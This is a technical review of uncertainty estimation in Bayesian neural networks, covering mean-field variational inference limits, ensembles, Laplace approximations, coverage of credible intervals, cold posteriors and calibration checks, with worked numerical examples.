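An approximate posterior can have both too much variance near the data and too little in the gaps. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves a limit on MFVI for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin on a line through it, the MFVI variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the variance is 0.01 at two such inputs, each in a cluster of data, it cannot exceed 0.02 at the origin, even if the exact posterior variance there is 0.5. A similar limit holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles.

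The limit comes from the independence of the weights. Given the hidden weights, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^p\mathrm{Var}_Q(w_j)\,\phi(u_j^\top x)^2$$

plus a constant if there is an output bias. Each squared ReLU curves upwards as a function of $x$, so the sum cannot have a bump between two low points. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, which would make a bump possible. The variation in the hidden weights adds a second part to the variance, and the proof shows that this part cannot create a large bump either.

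The same paper covers Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off hidden units at random when making predictions and treats the resulting variation as uncertainty. If the input units are never switched off, the variance of a one-hidden-layer network is a convex function of the input, so the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

To check that the exact posterior behaves differently, the researchers trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of two-dimensional data. They compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that targets the exact posterior, and with the infinite-width Gaussian process. The two references nearly matched, and both gave much more variance between the clusters than at them. MFVI and dropout gave as little variance between the clusters as at them. The supplement to *On the Expressiveness of Approximate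 Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* reports five-dimensional tests in which they often gave less variance between the clusters than at them.

Networks with two hidden layers can avoid the problem. For any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function, some MFVI distribution over a wide enough network comes arbitrarily close to both. But optimising the ELBO did not find such distributions. At every depth tested, the standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, a pattern that Odgers and colleagues later derived for linear regression. Even when optimisation started from a distribution with the correct shape, it removed the extra variance between the clusters, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

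These errors can make a method worse than random selection at choosing data. In one test, each method repeatedly added the point with the highest predictive variance to its training set, up to 50 points, from a 14-dimensional dataset on ship engines. With one hidden layer, this reduced the Gaussian process's test error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 under random selection. It raised MFVI's error from 0.15 under random selection to 0.94, about the error of always predicting the average. MFVI chose many points from the outer clusters and none from those nearest the centre.

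### Disagreement that shrinks in large models

Another common approach is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights and use the disagreement between the resulting networks to measure uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, attributes the better results of these ensembles to their covering several separate regions of good weights. Variational methods usually stay in one region and, according to the review, systematically underestimate uncertainty. Staying in one region cannot fully explain their errors, because in linear regression the exact posterior has a single peak and MFVI still gets the variance wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

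Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured uncertainty by the mutual information between the predicted class and the weights, which is zero if all sampled networks give the same probabilities. On MNIST, it fell as the number of parameters grew, although they had expected it to rise because a larger model can fit the data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected a peak. For those networks, it was also worse than guessing at separating unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 test images.

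Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the decline on MNIST and proposed an explanation, which he treats as a hypothesis. If independently trained networks have variance $v$ at some input, averages of $M$ networks have variance $v/M$, so the averages agree more as $M$ grows even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way. To test this, he used trained masks to extract ten subnetworks from one wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the training rewarded differences between the masks, so some of this disagreement may come from the method.

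He also argues that infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent all converge to the same function. This requires them to start from the same function. In that limit, a network that starts as $f_0$ and fits noiseless labels exactly ends up as

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$$

where $K$ is the kernel that describes gradient training. At inputs unrelated to the data the correction is small and the random $f_0$ remains, so the networks still disagree there.

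Ensembles and dropout do not sample from the exact posterior, so neither experiment shows that its variance collapses. As a BNN gets wider, its exact variance approaches the infinite-width value, and Rügamer showed that redundant weights add no predictive variance once the data identify the function. It is therefore also doubtful that more parameters must bring more predictive uncertainty.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks for graph-structured data had different weights but nearly the same predictions. The predictions still agreed when the test data differed from the training data and errors grew. On a traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty than the ensemble gave better probabilistic predictions.

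In language models, the decline is slower. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement by how much pooling several models' predictions lowers their loss. Disagreement fell as a power of model size, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold larger model had 17% to 37% less of it. The error that remained after pooling fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the models' avoidable error, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Models that shared more of their training disagreed less, which suggests that methods that explore only the region around one trained network miss part of the spread.

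### Linearised Laplace

Linearised Laplace also works around one trained network, but it restores the guarantee that data cannot raise the variance, at least relative to its own prior. It first finds the most probable weights $\hat\theta$ and then replaces the network with its tangent there:

$$f(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This is a linear model with $g(x)$ as its features. If the prior covariance is $\Sigma$ and the rows of $G$ are the gradients at the training inputs, the variance is

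$$g(x)^\top\Big(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac1{\sigma^2}G^\top G\Big)^{-1}g(x)\le g(x)^\top\Sigma\,g(x)$$

The right-hand side is the prior variance of the linearised model. It can differ greatly from the prior variance of the original network, because the gradients depend on weights already fitted to the labels.

The network $f(1)=wu$, with a standard normal prior on each weight, has prior variance 1. Suppose the noise variance is 2 and the observed label is 6. One of the two most probable weight settings is then $w=u=2$, where the gradient is $(2,2)$, so the network linearised there has prior variance 8. Conditioning on the label reduces this to $8/(1+8/2)=1.6$, which is 80% below the linearised prior variance but 60% above the original network's prior variance.

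The full matrix takes a lot of computation and memory for a large network, so people often keep only the diagonal of the inverse covariance. This gives each weight the variance $1/(\Sigma_D^{-1})_{jj}$, which is exactly the MFVI solution for the linearised model. The variance still cannot rise if the prior weights are independent, but the approximation has the same errors that Odgers and colleagues found, with too much variance on average at the training inputs and too little in other directions.

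## Does a lower predictive variance mean calibrated uncertainty?

A fall in predictive variance does not show that the remaining uncertainty is calibrated. If the true function is drawn from the prior, exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average, regardless of how much the variance fell. For a particular function, they can contain the truth nearly always or hardly ever. The problem is worse in overparameterised networks, because the prior still determines many of their predictions after training.

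### Average coverage under the prior

Draw a network's weights from the prior and use them to generate a dataset $D$, with the noise that the model assumes. Let $f$ be the latent output of this true network at a test input. After seeing $D$, choose any set $C(D)$ that has posterior probability 95%. Then

$$\Pr\big(f\in C(D)\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(f\in C(D)\mid D)\big]=\mathbb{E}[0.95]=0.95$$

The first step averages over datasets. The second holds because the weights were drawn from the prior, so the posterior is the actual distribution of $f$ given $D$.

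The proof does not depend on the number of weights, the number of training points or the variance. A network with a million weights and three training points has calibrated intervals in this sense, even at inputs where the variance has not fallen. The same proof applies to intervals for a new noisy label, provided that they account for the noise.

The result requires an exact posterior, the right noise distribution and a true function drawn from the prior. A real dataset usually comes from one unknown function that was not drawn from a Gaussian prior on network weights.

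### Coverage for one fixed truth

Return to the model with one weight and one observation, $y=w+\varepsilon$, where the prior and the noise both have variance 1. The 95% interval is $y/2\pm1.39$. Its centre misses $w$ by $(w-\varepsilon)/2$, so the interval contains $w$ whenever $|w-\varepsilon|<2.77$. Now fix the true weight and repeat only the noise:

| True weight | Variance ratio | Coverage of the 95% interval |
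|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 11% |

Coverage varies because the posterior mean lies halfway between the label and zero, which raises coverage when the true weight is near zero and lowers it when the weight is far away. Averaged over the prior, coverage is 95%, as the theorem states, because $w-\varepsilon$ then has variance 2 and lies within 2.77 of zero 95% of the time. True weights near zero are common under the prior, and their higher coverage offsets the lower coverage of the rare weights far from zero.

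More data solve the problem in this model. After $n$ observations, the pull towards zero shifts the posterior mean by $w/(n+1)$, which shrinks faster than the posterior standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. For a true weight of 4, coverage rises to 78% after ten observations and 93% after 100. This is an instance of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which requires many observations for each weight.

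### Wrong priors and wrong noise in large models

An overparameterised model has directions that no observation has constrained, and in those directions the prior alone determines the interval. In the earlier model $f(x)=w_1x+w_2x^2$, the noiseless observation $f(1)=1$ leaves $f(-1)$ with mean 0 and variance 2, so the 95% interval extends from −2.77 to 2.77. True weights $(w_1,w_2)$ of $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(3,-2)$ both produce this observation, but the interval contains the true $f(-1)$ only for the first pair, which gives 0, and not for the second, which gives −5. Prior variances of 100 would widen the interval to ±27.7, which contains both values.

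A network of finite width can partly correct a prior with the wrong scale, because large labels raise its variance in unseen directions. In one example, the linear network has as many hidden units as training points and twice as many input dimensions, and the true coefficients have four times their prior variance. With a fixed kernel, the data halve the variance at a typical new input, and 95% intervals contain the truth 67% of the time. In the finite network, the data do not reduce this variance, and the intervals are better, containing the truth 83% of the time.

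A large fall in variance can also come from a wrong assumption about noise. Suppose a model with one weight has 100 observations at $x=1$ and assumes a noise variance of 0.01, but the real noise variance is 1. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.01, while the typical error of the posterior mean is 0.1. The variance ratio is 0.0001 and the 95% interval has 16% coverage. With 10,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation and the typical error are both ten times smaller, so coverage stays at 16% even though the posterior contracts around the truth. With 100 observations, the opposite mistake, assuming a noise variance of 1 when it is 0.01, gives a ratio of 0.01 and coverage of almost 100%.

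A poor fit cannot widen the intervals when the variance does not depend on the labels, as in the infinitely wide network. The mistake may not show up in the training residuals either, because a network with enough weights can fit noisy labels almost exactly.

Fisher and Marzouk link another kind of overconfidence to models that are too restrictive. If the true function is $x^2$, the model is $wx$, and half the observations are at $x=1$ and half at $x=2$, then the slope converges to 1.8. The prediction at $x=2$ converges to 3.6 instead of 4 while its variance goes to zero, so coverage also goes to zero. A large network can represent $x^2$ and avoid this error. But it can also represent many other functions that fit the same data, and the prior determines how much probability each gets. Fisher and Marzouk therefore warn that the full Bayesian predictive distribution of such networks may be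 poorly calibrated.

### Smoothness and credible sets for functions

For an unknown function, coverage depends on whether the prior expects a smoother function than the true one. A standard simplified model shows this. Write the function as a sum of components ordered from coarse to fine, and suppose that $n$ training points reveal each coefficient with noise variance $1/n$. Coefficient $i$ has prior variance

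$$L_i=i^{-1-2\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the prior smoother, because the fine components have less variance. Suppose the squared coefficients of the true function decline as $i^{-1-2\beta}$, so that $\beta$ measures the function's smoothness in the same way.

The posterior variance of coefficient $i$ is $L_i/(1+nL_i)$. The posterior mean also shrinks the coefficient towards zero, which leaves an average error of $\theta_i/(1+nL_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is the true value. The data determine roughly the first $n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$ coefficients. Beyond those, the posterior mean is close to zero and the posterior variance is close to the prior variance, so the error is about as large as the true coefficient. Adding up all the components gives, for $\beta<1+2\alpha$,

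$$\frac{\text{total squared shrinkage error}}{\text{total posterior variance}}\;\propto\;n^{2(\alpha-\beta)/(1+2\alpha)}$$

If the true function is smoother than the prior expects ($\beta>\alpha$), this ratio goes to zero. The 95% credible ball, which contains all functions within some distance of the posterior mean and has 95% posterior probability, then covers the truth at least 95% of the time once $n$ is large. If the true function is rougher ($\beta<\alpha$), the ratio grows without limit and coverage goes to zero. If $\beta=\alpha$, coverage depends on the size of the true coefficients.

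With $\alpha=1$ and a smooth function with $\beta=2$, the squared shrinkage error is only about 0.3% of the posterior variance at $n=1{,}000$. For a rough function with $\beta=1/2$, it is about 7 times the posterior variance at $n=1{,}000$ and 67 times at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. The squared error falls tenfold over that increase in $n$, so the posterior is approaching the truth, but the credible ball is shrinking faster. Simulations by Nguyen and colleagues showed a similar problem at a single point. The posterior contracted, but every 95% interval missed a sharp notch.

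A deliberately rough prior gives safe coverage, but it makes the credible sets wider and learning slower. Estimating the smoothness from the data instead can't work for every function, because a function may look smooth in all the components that can be estimated from the data and be rough in the finer ones. A coverage guarantee for sets that adapt to the smoothness has to exclude such functions.

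*Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (2022) proves that a two-step method with neural networks recovers the unknown function at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and gives credible sets with guaranteed coverage. The method is empirical Bayes, meaning it uses the data to set part of the prior. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to an ordinary BNN with fixed Gaussian priors on all its weights. The paper also notes that little was known about the reliability of Bayesian uncertainty in deep networks.

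### Early measurements on classifiers

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, calculated calibration exactly for a simplified network in which the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. The labels are binary, with probabilities that depend on a random linear function of the inputs. The study used twice as many training points as input dimensions and varied the number of hidden units from far fewer than the number of training points to far more.

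They took all test inputs to which a classifier gave a 75% probability of "yes" and calculated how often the answer was yes. A single network trained with almost no penalty on large weights (regularisation) was overconfident at every size. It was most overconfident at the size where it could only just separate the training labels perfectly, and its 75% predictions there were right only half the time. Beyond that size, adding hidden units improved calibration.

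Averaging over the posterior did not guarantee better results, and calibration depended on the prior variance. With the prior variance that minimised test error, the Bayesian classifier was consistently overconfident, and its error differed from that of a single regularised network by only about 0.00001. With the prior variance that made the training labels most probable, its calibration was close to perfect at every size, but its test error was somewhat higher.

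The Laplace approximation always lowered the single network's confidence, which improved calibration when the network was overconfident and worsened it when the network was already calibrated. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's final score by a constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the calibration error to about 0.1%. These results are for Gaussian inputs and a network that does not learn its hidden features.

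Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, studied full networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They ran it on 512 specialised processors, and the run on CIFAR-10 images took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The chains agreed well on predictions but less well on weights.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, HMC was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and 83.4% for a single network. HMC was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its predicted probabilities implied, while the single network was very overconfident. The ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, but mean-field inference matched HMC's predictions least closely of the Bayesian approximations. Good calibration on ordinary test images is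 therefore weak evidence that an approximation resembles the exact posterior.

For some test images, the HMC samples alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that nearly every sampled network may be overconfident while their average is still well calibrated. In that case, the networks' disagreement keeps the average from being overconfident. If they all gave the same near-certain answer, the predictive variance would be lower, but the average would be as overconfident as the individual networks.

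#### Corrupted images

The ranking changed on corrupted versions of the same images, where HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9% and the ensemble's only to 77.0%. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to weights that the training data leave unconstrained. The BNN was more than five percentage points better than a network with the single most probable setting of the weights on ordinary images, but on heavily pixelated images it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for that network.

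Their simplest case is a pixel that is zero (black) in every training image. The weights attached to it multiply zero, so they never affect the fit. If they are independent of the other weights under the prior, their posterior equals their prior. When noise later makes that pixel bright, each sampled network multiplies its value by weights drawn from the prior. The most probable setting has those weights at zero, so the pixel has no effect on the output.

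In a model that is linear in its weights, this would raise the variance without changing the mean prediction. In a ReLU network, the mean changes too. For example, suppose the other pixels contribute 1 to a hidden unit's input, and the bright pixel has value 3 and a standard normal weight. The bright pixel then raises the unit's average output from 1 to 1.76.

The problem extends to any linear combination of pixels that is zero throughout the training data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reduced it with a prior that gives little variance to first-layer weights in such directions. The training labels could not have shown which prior was better, because those weights had no effect on the training predictions.

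These experiments measured accuracy under corruption, not coverage, but they show that a posterior can perform well on familiar inputs and still depend on arbitrary features of the prior on unfamiliar ones.

### Coverage tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) measured coverage directly in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They fitted networks with 20 to 2,000 hidden units to 500 noisy observations of the curve $x^2\sin(10x)$, then counted how many of 100 test values fell inside the 95% intervals, separately for the latent curve and for noisy observations. HMC predicted the curve more accurately than mean-field inference at every width, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow, and more so than those of mean-field inference.

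They then removed the observations at both ends of the input range and tested the networks there. HMC's coverage was close to zero. Mean-field inference with ReLU units did better as the width grew, but with 200 hidden units neither method's uncertainty increased noticeably in the unseen regions.

Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the HMC chains failed to explore the whole posterior. Their prior on the noise standard deviation may also have contributed. It is a half-normal distribution with parameter 0.001, while the parameter of the real noise is 0.25. A network that fits the true curve would estimate a noise variance about 27% too low if both parameters are variances, or about 91% too low if both are standard deviations. Either error makes intervals for the curve too narrow, even with a perfect sampler. The result is therefore stronger evidence about BNNs as people actually set them up than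 about the exact posterior under a well-chosen model.

A simulation by Melev and Kauermann avoids the sampling problem by using linear regression. They fitted 20 coefficients to 30 observations and aimed for 90% coverage, which the Bayesian intervals never reached. As the prior moved away from the truth, the coverage of these intervals fell to about 50% while their width stayed the same. Intervals calibrated on 30 further observations widened as the prior moved away, and came closer to the target. However, the calibrated intervals had an advantage because they used twice as much data.

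*Bayesian Neural Factor Copula Model for Spatial Data* (2026) uses a neural network to describe how measurements at different places depend on one another, and samples the network's weights. Its 95% intervals at unobserved locations had close to 95% coverage in every simulated scenario. On one simulated dataset, however, a simpler model without a neural network had a smaller calibration error over all interval levels.

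*Emulating compact binary population synthesis simulations with uncertainty quantification and model comparison* (2025) tests networks that imitate slow simulations of pairs of stars. The Bayesian version was better calibrated than ensembles of hundreds of separately trained networks. However, the researchers used coverage to choose one of its settings, so its good calibration is partly due to tuning. Coverage was low when all the sampler's chains got stuck at local maxima of the likelihood, so low coverage can result from failed sampling rather than a bad model.

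*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) started many short chains from separately trained networks and compared the resulting predictions with those of the networks themselves. The score was the average log probability density of held-out labels, which rewards both accuracy and a suitable width. Sampling improved the score on all six regression datasets. On the protein data it rose from −1.02 to −0.75, while the typical error fell by only 5%. For Gaussian forecasts of constant, well-chosen width, a 5% smaller error would add about 0.06, so most of the 0.27 gain must have come from better widths or shapes of the predictive distributions.

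The successful tests mostly used inputs similar to the training inputs, or tuned the uncertainty against held-out data. The worst failures came from a wrong prior or from inputs outside the training range. This matches the theory, in which the prior matters most where the data do little to constrain the predictions.

### Does cooling work because the posterior is underconfident?

Many image classifiers predict better with a cold posterior (temperature $T<1$), which is narrower than the standard one. One explanation is that the standard posterior is underconfident. If that were true in general, lower variance would usually mean better calibration.

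Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, give evidence for part of this explanation. The labels in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 are very reliable, but BNNs trained on them often behave as if many labels were wrong, and so fit the training data too loosely. In regression, one could correct this by lowering the assumed noise variance. The standard classification likelihood has no such parameter, but cooling the posterior has a similar effect.

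They first tried making the usual Gaussian prior more confident by enlarging the weights. Networks drawn from the prior then made more confident predictions, but this barely changed the posterior's confidence, which stayed low at $T=1$ for every prior scale. With a cold posterior, a prior with confidence near 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, could lead to 99% confidence after training. The prior's confidence is therefore a poor predictor of the posterior's confidence, just as the prior variance was a poor predictor of coverage.

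Their alternative, DirClip, is a prior on the network's predictions for the training images. It favours predictions that give one class nearly all the probability, whichever class that is. They capped its density because the total probability would otherwise be infinite and no valid posterior would exist. With this prior, the ordinary posterior at $T=1$ nearly matched the performance of a cold one. A better assumption about label noise can therefore provide the benefit of cooling without departing from Bayes' rule.

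But the underconfidence has several possible causes. The strongest evidence is for data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Marek and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the usual way of adding augmentation counts each image too few times. This weakens the likelihood, and cooling restores the lost weight. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues repeated the original cold-posterior experiments without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

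Augmentation may not fully explain why cooling helps. Marek and colleagues report that one study built augmentation into the model in a more principled way and still found that cooling helped. Another possible explanation is the selection of benchmark images. Curators often keep only images on which several people agree, which makes the labels more informative than the likelihood assumes. However, the HMC experiments used the same curated images and showed no cold-posterior effect, which is evidence against this explanation. A third possible explanation is a poor prior, since cooling helped more when the training set was smaller and the prior therefore mattered more. With mean-field inference, excess variance at typical inputs is a further cause.

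The HMC results also show that an underconfident posterior can predict well without cooling. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, HMC was underconfident but still predicted well at $T=1$. On film reviews, accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T=1$, although slightly colder posteriors had a lower calibration error.

Cooling cannot fix calibration in general, because it helps only where the intervals were too wide and makes calibration worse everywhere else. In the model with one weight, cooling to $T=0.5$ halves the posterior variance without moving the mean. Coverage of the 95% interval improves from 99% to exactly 95% if the true weight is 0, but falls from 11% to 2% if the true weight is 4. Averaged over the prior, coverage falls from 95% to 83%.

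### Checks that measure calibration

One useful check puts the fractional fall in variance, $1-r(x)$, next to the posterior z-score, which is the error of the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation. If the model generates the truth and the data, the square of the z-score averages 1. The examples in this section give the following values:

| Example | Fall in variance | Typical size of z-score |
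|---|---|---|
| One observation, true weight 0 | 50% | 0.7 |
| One observation, true weight 4 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 100 observations, noise variance assumed 0.01 but really 1 | 99.99% | 10 |
| 100 observations, noise variance assumed 1 but really 0.01, true weight 1 | 99% | 0.14 |
| Two weights, true value of $f(-1)$ equal to −5 | 0% | 3.5 |

When the variance falls a lot, a large z-score means the model is overconfident, while a tiny one means the interval could have been much narrower. If the variance has hardly fallen and the z-score is large, the prior conflicts with the truth. The check requires the true latent output, so it works only in simulations, and its results apply only to the functions simulated.

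Simulation-based calibration tests whether an algorithm computes the posterior correctly. One draws weights from the prior, generates a dataset from them, runs the algorithm, and counts how many posterior draws of $f(x)$ lie below the true value. This count is the true value's rank. Over many repetitions the ranks should be uniform, because the true value and the posterior draws have the same distribution given the dataset. If the computed posterior is too narrow, the true value is often more extreme than all the draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) uses this test and also compares stated with actual coverage at 20 levels. For a BNN the test takes a lot of computation, since every repetition needs a new fit.

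An algorithm can pass a calibration check without learning anything from the data. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images from the Legacy Survey* (2025) points out that returning the prior unchanged gives perfect agreement between stated and actual coverage. A wide mean-field network that has reverted to its prior would therefore pass. The variance ratio reveals this failure because it stays at 1 where the exact ratio is lower. Ranking the likelihood of the labels also reveals it, since the weights that generated the labels usually fit them better than random draws from the prior do.

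Passing the test also doesn't imply good coverage for any particular function. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes that expected coverage is an average, which need not hold for every observation or parameter value. The exact posterior in the one-weight model passes the test but has 11% coverage when the true weight is 4. The simulations also use the model's own prior and noise, so they cannot detect whether either is wrong for the real data.

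One can detect such errors by computing intervals for held-out labels and measuring coverage, the fraction of labels that fall inside their intervals. With 100 test points, the measured coverage of a calibrated 95% interval varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Coverage can also be 95% overall but 90% on one half of the inputs and 100% on the other, so it helps to measure it separately for different kinds of input.

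Label noise can hide a serious error in the latent variance. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, the posterior gives the latent output a standard deviation of 0.1, and the real errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% intervals for the latent output then have 49% coverage, but those for noisy labels have 94%. The error matters little for predicting labels, but anyone who uses the latent variance to decide where to collect more data would be relying on a value nine times too small. Repeated measurements at the same test input, or a simulation with a known function, would reveal the error.

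Testing on inputs like the training data does not show how the network behaves on other inputs. If the border pixels are black in every held-out image too, even a large number of those images cannot reveal the effect of the random weights attached to those pixels. Measuring coverage on corrupted images or on a region removed from the training data can reveal such effects, as in the experiments by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues and by Sheinkman and Wade. Each test shows only how the network handles the particular change it includes.

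If the intervals fail on held-out data, one can adjust them until they reach the target coverage. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* describes replacing the stated level with whichever level gives the desired coverage on a calibration set. This is only approximate when the calibration set is finite, and conformal prediction corrects for the set's size to guarantee coverage. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) combines such a correction with a Bayesian model and reports better coverage than standard BNNs in various regression problems. The guarantee again holds only on average over inputs, and it assumes new points come from the same distribution as the calibration points, so it does not extend to shifted inputs.
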